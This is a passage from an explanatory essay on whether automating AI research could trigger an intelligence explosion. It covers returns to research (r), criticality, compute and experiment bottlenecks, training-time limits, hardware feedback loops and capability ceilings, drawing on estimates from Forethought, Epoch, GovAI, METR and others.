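Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have argued that AI could pass through the human range of ability very quickly. Human brains are all roughly the same size and design, so the gap between an average person and a genius may be tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. On a scale that runs from mice to machines far more capable than people, humans would occupy a narrow band. AI that improved at a steady pace would spend a long time below that band and then seem to jump above it.

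The width of the band depends on the measure, so people with similar brains may get different results. Lewis gives the example of the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who didn't run ten times as fast as an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times as hard. But on measures such as championships and lifetime earnings, great players can differ from the rest by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Changing the scale can make AI's progress look sudden without changing how long it takes. Suppose a champion's chess rating is 1,200 Elo points above a beginner's, and a program that starts at the beginner's level gains 40 points a year. Its rating rises steadily and matches the champion's after 30 years. On a scale where strength grows tenfold with every 400 Elo points, the program is at only 3% of the champion's level after 15 years and 10% after 20, then climbs rapidly and passes the champion, also after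 30 years.

The argument therefore depends on how long AI takes to get from one level of human skill to another. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers finished certain tasks about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired to set baseline times. AI would cover that tenfold difference, or 3.3 doublings, in a little over a year if time horizons double every four months. This supports the idea that AI passes quickly through part of the human range, though the tasks came from maintaining METR's own code, which its engineers presumably knew well.

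Other gaps between people are much wider. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. An AI a hundred times better than that physicist might still be far less capable than Einstein. A scale that makes AI progress look explosive also widens the gaps between people.

AI also reaches human level in some skills before others. The people METR used to time its tasks had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, which leading models passed in early 2025. A year later the best horizon was about eight times as long, yet Anthropic still found Claude much worse than people at choosing research goals. AI may pass through the human range suddenly in one skill and slowly in another, and an average of the two would hide this.

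### What a useful measure would need

Even a measure with clear units may provide little information about the consequences of AI. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends checking whether a benchmark's units mean anything before extending its trend line. A test's designer can include many problems of similar difficulty, so that one new skill raises the score by 20 points. The essay describes quantities such as an AI agent's profits, or how much AI speeds up people's work, as more trustworthy.

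Lewis considers economic measures the least bad. A doubling of unemployment would clearly matter, but it isn't obvious why anyone should care if the ECI reaches 300. But economic measures also depend on how quickly people adopt AI and how they use it. He notes that as time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers first found a slowdown of about 20% with AI and later a speed-up of about 20%, though the later result came with many caveats.

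For an intelligence explosion, the most useful measure would be the speed of AI research. If AI lets a team reach in six months a level that would otherwise have taken twelve, the team's research is twice as fast. This is true whether one measures the level in points, hours or odds, because the comparison depends only on how long the team takes to reach it.

It is hard to know what the team would have done without AI, because there is no identical company working without it to compare against. Researchers can extend the trend from before AI helped, but they must then decide on which scale that trend was straight. They can also run experiments in which some people work with AI and others without it, though these usually cover short tasks rather than years of research. Even a good measurement of today's speed would not show whether the next improvement will take more work than the last.

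## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

When AI systems do AI research, each improvement enlarges the research workforce, because more efficient software gets more work out of the same chips. But the remaining ideas also get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, whether an explosion happens depends on which effect is stronger.

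Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show both outcomes with a small example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI writes one research paper a month, and its first two papers make the software twice as efficient. The same chips can then run two AIs, which together write two papers a month.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, so the first three take 2, 6 and 18 papers. The workforce only doubles each time, so these doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, so the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. These doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

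Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up in the second because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the one before, doublings would neither speed up nor slow down. The number of chips never changes, so the second version is a software intelligence explosion, meaning one driven by better algorithms alone.

### The research equation

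Most recent models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the level of a technology (here, the efficiency of AI software), L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant, then:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The other two letters stand for the two kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
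- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy ideas that AI researchers have already used. They removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and they can't make either gain again.

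With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down whenever β is above zero. It stays steady only if the workforce keeps growing. If research labour grows at a constant percentage rate, technology settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. This ratio is the returns parameter:

r = λ/β

It tells us how many times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Now let AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A, and combining the constants into k, gives:

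dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with a growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if p is above 1, which is the same as λ being larger than β, or r being above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

Eth and Davidson also count improvements in the quality of AI systems. They treat software as having doubled if an improvement raises the systems' total research output as much as running twice as many of them would.

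### Three values of r

The table shows how long each doubling takes for three values of r, if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Fifth | 96 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
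| Time for ten doublings | 511 years | 5 years | 19.8 months |

At r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last. The workforce has only doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes twice as long and growth is linear, as in the model from *Takeoff Speed*. This happens even though no person takes part in the research, so fully automating AI research is not enough to produce an explosion.

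At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so each doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. Even a slightly higher r eventually makes growth faster than exponential, and a slightly lower one makes it slower.

At r = 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 71% as long. The doubling times add up to about 3.4 times the first one, and the model reaches infinity after 20.5 months, which no real system would do.

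Whether growth accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. If r is 2 and λ is 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity in 6.3 times the time the first doubling took.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. The starting speed matters for the first few doublings, and r matters more and more after that.

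### Just below and just above criticality

In a nuclear reactor, an atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of further splits each split causes. A reactor is critical when k is exactly 1.

Suppose that 1,000 atoms split at the start. If k is 0.99, the next generation has 990 splits, and the reaction dies out after about 100,000 splits in all. If k is 1.01, the thousandth generation has about 21 million splits. The two reactions look similar at first, with about 900 splits in the tenth generation of one and about 1,100 in the tenth generation of the other.

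Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI by comparing how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder that research has become. Some of the potential gain is lost, for instance because the AI's proposals fail their tests. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, and the effects die away if it is below 1.

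Progress can be fast even when the loop of improvements is below criticality, the point at which it becomes self-sustaining. A company that spends more money or hires more staff will improve its models faster, but in Burtsev's basic model this doesn't bring the loop any closer to criticality. A reactor below criticality can likewise produce plenty of energy if an outside source keeps supplying neutrons. A loop that has just become self-sustaining may also grow too slowly at first for anyone to tell it apart from ordinary progress.

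The delay before an improvement reaches a working successor also limits the speed. Burtsev finds that, however productive the research becomes, the extra progress from one improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra progress takes almost two years to double. Nuclear engineers depend on a similar delay. A small share of the neutrons in a reactor emerges seconds late, which gives operators time to control the reactor.

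Measurements at a single company can miss a self-sustaining loop, because improvements spread between companies. For example, if each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other, it leads to 1.1 in total. The loop sustains itself across the two companies, even though measuring either one alone would show only 0.7, which is below the threshold of 1.

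The analogy is imperfect because a reactor's operators know the physics and can measure k, while the equivalent number for AI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Burtsev also shows that this number must drop below 1 if a line of research nears a limit, although a new approach might raise it again. An explosion could therefore start, run for a while and stop.

### Estimating r from human research

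Nobody has yet seen AI research run without people, so researchers estimate r from the period when people did the work. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are continuous, so if efficiency doubles and effort triples in a year, r is ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, mostly from Epoch AI, and Tadepalli lists some later ones:

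| What researchers improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | – | Forethought |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Forethought |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | – | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |

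Most of the central estimates are above 1, but several of the ranges include 1. The image-recognition estimate measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, whose average ability may have changed over time. It also measures the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to operate each one.

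Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures. They thought r might be up to twice as high because improvements in training combine with improvements in how people use a finished model, and might be twice as high again because the estimates leave out new abilities. This gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for their experiments, which an AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would lack.

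The adjustments are reasonable, but they are based on judgement rather than measurement. Each is large enough to change the predicted outcome from a fizzle to an explosion, or the reverse. The final range runs from linear growth to the case in the table that reaches infinity within two years.

The basic growth rates are uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the published figures for language models. By some estimates, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Another estimate is ten times, and another is 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year.

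If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1, which is the value the economists use. If efficiency grows tenfold while effort doubles, r is 3.3. If efficiency grows by half while effort triples, r is 0.37. All three combinations use published numbers.

### Better researchers or more of them

The simple model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, who works at GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

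Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into two parts. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. Each part has its own returns ratio, and an explosion requires both ratios to be above 1. The lower ratio eventually determines how growth behaves.

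The efficiency ratio is a version of r. Tadepalli estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. These rates give a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability ratio takes more steps to estimate. Tadepalli starts from METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of this growth to software rather than extra computing power. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After an adjustment for how well AI's tasks can substitute for human ones, the capability returns come to 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

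The 60% figure is a weak point because it comes from 96 tasks that METR chose for a test, not from a record of how AI researchers spend their time. If the figure were right, one year at the 131-day pace would leave less than a tenth of the remaining human work. A company's research may contain many more long tasks than METR's collection, which would make the capability returns lower.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of values for the inputs. The median capability ratio in these simulations was 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45. The results fell into four groups:

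- Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of draws.
- Only the capability ratio was above 1 in 37%.
- Only the efficiency ratio was above 1 in 7%.
- Neither was above 1 in 7%.

Tadepalli warns against reading the first number as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges for the inputs reflect disagreement among published estimates and the data are poor. The paper places more weight on the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws.

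Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of that rate. The highest estimate, used alone, would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, and the lowest would give about 0.1. The lowest counts only improvements that help small and large models equally, and leaves out the much bigger gains that appeared as companies trained larger models.

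### A test for today's loop

The returns parameter describes research that AI has taken over completely. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop can sustain itself now, while people still do much of the work. It can if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency produces models that add enough research for the next doubling to take no longer than the last.

With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. The economists estimate that a doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points, so each additional point has to make research roughly 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

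Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold of 15% per point with the gains that Anthropic's staff have reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

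In reactor terms, k is about 0.6, which is 9% divided by the threshold of 15%. A 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to a further 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. The feedback could then account for a large part of AI progress without being strong enough to sustain itself.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The economists believe the benefit per point has been rising. Two of them, in a research note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their calculation is less reassuring about the latest models than about the past two years on average.

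### Do ideas run out too fast?

Many critics of the intelligence explosion think that diminishing returns will outweigh the gains from self-improvement. In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet pointed out that self-improving systems, such as science, already exist. Scientific discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists make more discoveries. The number of people and the amount of money devoted to science have also grown exponentially. Yet Chollet judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear, because each field gets harder as it matures and larger research communities are harder to coordinate.

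His comparison rebuts the claim that a self-improving system must explode. Its implications for r are less clear, because "scientific progress" has no agreed unit, and progress that is linear on one measure can be exponential on another.

David Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues provided the best-known evidence for this in 2020. They found that keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

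This shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1. Chip density doubled about 21 times over those roughly four decades, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar values for computing hardware, around 7 over the long run and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. The best-known example of ideas getting harder to find therefore comes from a field with very high returns. Chip progress didn't become explosive because people designed the chips, and the number of people didn't grow in step with that progress.

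Evidence from other fields supports the critics. Income per person has grown more slowly than research effort for many decades, which implies an r below 1 for the economy as a whole. The central estimate for computer chess is also below 1. We can't tell from general facts about research which of these examples AI will resemble.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued for strong returns on cognitive reinvestment. These returns, which he called the central issue, are what a mind gains by using its improved thinking to improve itself further. He considered the history of science a poor guide to them because scientists have gained colleagues, instruments and computers, but their brains have stayed much the same. Nobody has seen what happens to research when researchers become more intelligent.

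Yudkowsky turned to evolution for evidence about better brains. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and their abilities grew enormously, even though natural selection did not become much more effective during that time. He reasoned that if each gain in intelligence had been far harder to produce than the last, the process should have nearly stopped before it reached humans.

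The evolutionary record is evidence against a sharp rise in difficulty just below human intelligence, but it doesn't give a value for r, because it shows only what evolution gained from better brains and not how much those brains would gain by trying to design their successors. Chollet would add that much of what people can do comes from language, tools and accumulated knowledge, and that an isolated human with the same brain would achieve very little.

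Yudkowsky's argument does expose a gap in the estimates, which come from human researchers whose numbers grew but whose abilities stayed in the same range. Tadepalli acknowledges that the two-part model counts superhuman skill at a task only as extra efficiency. So it leaves out an explosion in which AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to investigate. If choosing well saves most of the effort researchers now spend on ideas that fail, the true returns could be much higher than the historical ones. They could also be lower if success depends mostly on trying many things.

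A later blog post, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, grants that an AI slightly better than its designers could build a better one, but argues that improvements will become harder to find as AI learns to improve itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that the best quantitative models, especially one by Tom Davidson, suggest that the explosion will happen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because whether growth accelerates in the models in this section depends on the returns the modeller assumes, and the range that Davidson and Eth gave for those returns in 2025 included values both above and below 1.

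Both sides can agree that r must fall eventually. There is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and near that limit more research would barely help. Some parts of AI software may already be close to it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency and so can improve by at most a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still be able to improve a lot.

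Eth and Davidson see no reason why the overall limit should lie just above human ability. Humans were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, which doesn't make them the most intelligent possible. Companies will probably train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, so there should be room for AI to learn more efficiently.

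Even a temporary period of high returns could change a great deal. In the six-month example above, the software becomes about a thousand times as efficient if r stays at 2 for ten doublings, which take about 20 months. If AI takes over research early, while many of the easier ideas remain, r is more likely to be above 1.

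## What could hold the loop back: computing power, experiments and time

The calculations about r assume that AI researchers never have to wait for anything. In practice they would wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do, for experiments to run and for new models to train. These delays are the main reason to expect capability to double over months rather than every hour, as in the earlier example.

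### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project goes ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at its own part. If AI does its part ten times as fast instead of instantly, the project takes 19 days, and the speed-up is only a little over five. In general, if AI does a share a of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

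1 / (1 − a + a/s)

As s grows, this approaches 1/(1 − a). Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. The limit depends on the share of work left for people, so going from 90% automation to 95% doubles the limit, just as going from 0% to 50% does. At 99% automation, the limit is a 100-fold speedup.

In a company, where many people work at once, even the tenfold gain depends on reassigning people. If AI took over the jobs of 90 researchers out of 100 and those 90 went home, the other ten would finish their part no sooner than before. The 90 would have to move to the remaining tasks and be good at them. Eth and Davidson expect people to concentrate on such bottlenecks, but moving people there may not work well if the remaining task is choosing what to research. Cunningham and colleagues give AI agents' lack of "taste" as one reason human labour could stay scarce.

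The usual reply is that the human share won't stay at 10%. Tadepalli models it as shrinking whenever AI improves. If it halved with every generation of AI, the speed limit would double each time. GovAI cites a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and three colleagues in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, cause an explosion despite these bottlenecks. But GovAI says that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, and the last few could take much longer than the first. If AI never learned to do the final 1%, research could speed up at most a hundredfold, which would still fit a century of work into a year.

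### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to train and test models to find out which ideas work, and this takes computing power. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million new AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much a shortage of computing power would slow the loop depends on how easily research labour can replace computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and a company responds by using 2% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2. If the company never changes the mix, the elasticity is 0. For a taxi firm's drivers and cars, it is close to 0, because a second driver in the same car doesn't carry any more passengers.

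If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is above 1, the two are substitutes, and adding researchers can keep speeding up the work even if the number of chips never changes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without more chips only moves the work towards a maximum speed.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of this number for AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

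Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. For the second, they assumed that researchers need experiments about as large as the company's biggest training runs, and the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, an elasticity of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more of these large experiments.

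The two versions disagree because they measure the price of computing differently. AI companies shifted their budgets from wages towards computing. One version uses the price of a calculation, which fell sharply compared with wages, so the shift means that companies were substituting computing for staff. The other uses the price of one experiment on the scale of the biggest training runs, which grew so fast that this price rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a larger share of their budgets on computing even as it became more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

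Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on computing for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments each company could run, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate, which depends on that number, badly wrong. The first estimate fell from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89) when they calculated the price of computing differently.

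In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 makes a software intelligence explosion implausible unless each improvement makes later ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause an explosion. They doubt that this is the case.

### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

Tom Davidson replied to the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He took on a version from Epoch AI, which pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that puts the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. A standard economic formula turns any elasticity σ below 1 into a maximum speed. If labour and computing have equal weight and the number of chips stays the same, unlimited labour can make research at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times as fast as it is today:

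| Elasticity | Maximum speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

When the elasticity is close to 1, small differences in it greatly change the maximum speed. Whitfill and Wu's figure of 0.89, though below 1, would allow research to become about 300 times as fast. The weights also affect the maximum. If computing had a weight of 30% instead of 50%, the maximum in the second row would be about 20 times today's speed.

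Davidson finds the first rows hard to believe because they imply that trillions of superintelligent researchers could improve algorithms only a few times as fast as today's staff do. He thinks the true elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

He argues that factory data reflect the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones, and that intelligence matters more in research than on a production line. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. The factory data also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten.

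Experiments also need less computing power as algorithms improve. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear and learn more from small models. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

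A sceptic can answer that experiments on small models don't show what works in the largest ones. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because the total supply of computing power grew throughout those years. Eth and Davidson themselves suggest that researchers may have been finding the easy ideas at each new scale, and without new chips there would be no new scale to explore.

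Davidson concludes that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop an explosion at the start, but could once AI was contributing around 100,000 times as much research labour as people. He gives a very tentative 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite this limit. He sets a high bar for an explosion, requiring software to improve enough within a year to match a 100,000-fold increase in computing power for training.

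GovAI, writing more than a year later, still calls the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they have to. The companies could help settle this by publishing how often ideas that worked in small models also worked in large ones.

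### Why the doubling time is unlikely to be an hour

Some steps take time however many researchers and chips are available. According to GovAI, training a leading model can take three months or more. Even if it took only a week (168 hours), doubling capability every hour would require each new model to be 2^168 (a 51-digit number) times as capable as the one before.

Not every improvement requires a new model. Ord describes feedback loops of very different lengths:

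- It can take seconds to improve a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work.
- It takes months to develop better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities.
- It can take decades to replace extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips.

The fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An AI agent that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold might improve for a while, but Ord thinks the gains would be very unlikely to continue without limit if the underlying model stayed the same. To go further, the agent would need a better model, which would take longer to develop.

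Companies could shorten that wait. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times as efficient. The company uses part of the gain to finish three times as fast and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. A two-month run then takes about 20 days. Companies would have more reason to do this during an explosion, when a model that took months to train might be out of date by the time it was finished.

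If the first training run took three months and each later run took 30% less time than the one before, ten runs would take less than ten months instead of thirty. But a company that uses efficiency gains to finish sooner can't also use them to train a more capable model. Companies can also keep improving a finished model with further training, which usually takes much less time, though GovAI says it is unclear how far this can go.

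### Ord's four phases

The generation time could therefore fall a long way, but Ord doubts that it could fall to zero, because every kind of improvement probably needs some minimum amount of time. If the generation time reaches a minimum, and each generation improves capability by the same percentage, he expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases.

In the table's illustrative example, each generation is 41% more capable than the last, so capability doubles every two generations. The time per generation falls from a year to two months.

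| Phase | What happens | Generation time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | People do the research | 12 months | 1.4 times |
| Acceleration | AI does more and more of it | falls from 12 months to 2 | rises from 1.4 times to 8 |
| Faster exponential | AI does all of it, at a steady pace | 2 months | 8 times |
| Levelling off | Capability approaches a ceiling | 2 months | falls until growth stops |

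Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase. When the generation time stops falling, the percentage growth rate stops rising, even though nothing has gone wrong with the research. Ord notes that the growth rate would rise more slowly towards the end of the phase, which might give an attentive observer some warning.

The third phase would still be very fast. Capability would grow eightfold each year, or more than 500-fold in three years. The same growth would take 18 years in the first phase.

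Ord's view that a floor on generation time ends the super-exponential phase assumes that every generation brings the same percentage gain. If each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would remain faster than exponential even with a fixed generation time, as in the earlier example where the level rose from 2 to 6 to 42. If each generation added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear.

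Policy could also set a minimum time between model generations. If companies adopted the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, there could be at most about four to six generations a year. If each model doubled its predecessor's capability, capability could still grow 16- to 64-fold a year, so a waiting period limits growth more when the gains per generation are small.

### The slower loops through chips

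The idea of a software intelligence explosion assumes a fixed stock of chips, but AI could also help improve and produce them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI helps design better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, it helps pay for and build more of them.

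In the production loop that 80,000 Hours describes, a chip that costs $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do a skilled office worker's job. The company running it can spend the profit on more chips, which earn more money, until another chip no longer earns more than it costs.

80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop. It reports that leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. The income from more chips therefore seems to have been enough to keep the loop going, although the companies have also relied on investors, and some of the revenue came from better software.

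Hardware research has had high returns, but GovAI describes cycles of chip design and production as taking years. Developers can use a better algorithm almost as soon as they have tested it, but a better chip needs a manufacturing process, and a larger supply of chips may need a new factory. 80,000 Hours suggests that an intelligence explosion driven by hardware might unfold over five to 20 years rather than months.

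| Loop | Time for one trip | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | seconds to months | tasks AI can't do, experiments, training time, data |
| Chip technology | years, sometimes decades | physical tests, new manufacturing equipment, the limits of silicon |
| Chip production | years | factory construction, electricity, money |

The physical loops could speed up. 80,000 Hours points out that fruit flies can copy a brain and a small body in about a week. This shows that fast physical reproduction is possible, but it is little help in predicting when, if ever, people or AI systems could build a chip factory nearly as fast.

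The loops also affect one another. Chip production can ease the shortage of computing power that holds back software, because more chips allow more experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, software research can speed up only as fast as companies gain the capacity for more large experiments, so the slower loop of chip production would limit software progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit the future supply of computing power.

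### How high the ceilings are

Even a loop that overcomes all of these delays must level off somewhere, and Ord distinguishes several limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program that could run on the same chip. The energy and materials within reach are also limited, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars.

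Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, could lose a game from a bad enough position and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until AI reached these limits, because it could stop much earlier at another limit or at some weakness in the AI system that started it.

A shortage of training data may be the first of these limits to take effect. GovAI cites a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies already get around these problems with reinforcement learning. AI research suits the method fairly well because an agent can test a change to a program and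 measure the result, whereas in biology the result may depend on a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. AI could therefore become very good at the skills that drive the software loop but be much weaker in other areas.

Even if there is a ceiling, the jump before it could be large or small. On an ordinary S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling is 1,000 times human level, a system at human level grows at 99.9% of the rate it would have without a ceiling. At 100 times human level it still grows at 90% of that rate, and it reaches 500 times human level only about one doubling time later than it would without a ceiling. If the ceiling is twice human level, growth has already fallen to half its unlimited rate when the system reaches human level.

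A sceptic who relies on ceilings therefore has to show that one is close. Eth and Davidson doubt that one is, because people still gain from larger populations, more specialisation and new ideas passed on through culture. That is better evidence about what many minds can achieve together than about how capable a single mind can become. But even a ceiling far below the limits of physics could leave room for a large jump. If the ceiling were 100 times human level, and capability doubled every four months at first but slowed as it neared the ceiling, AI could go from human level to 50 times that level in a little over two years.

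## Fast and slow take-off: definitions, arguments and estimates

If AI went from human level to 50 times that level in a little over two years, some writers would call the take-off slow and others would call it fast. This is partly because they define speed differently. Some measure the time between different pairs of events, and others don't define speed by time at all. They also disagree about what will happen, mostly about how AI will affect the world before it becomes superhuman.

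### What counts as fast

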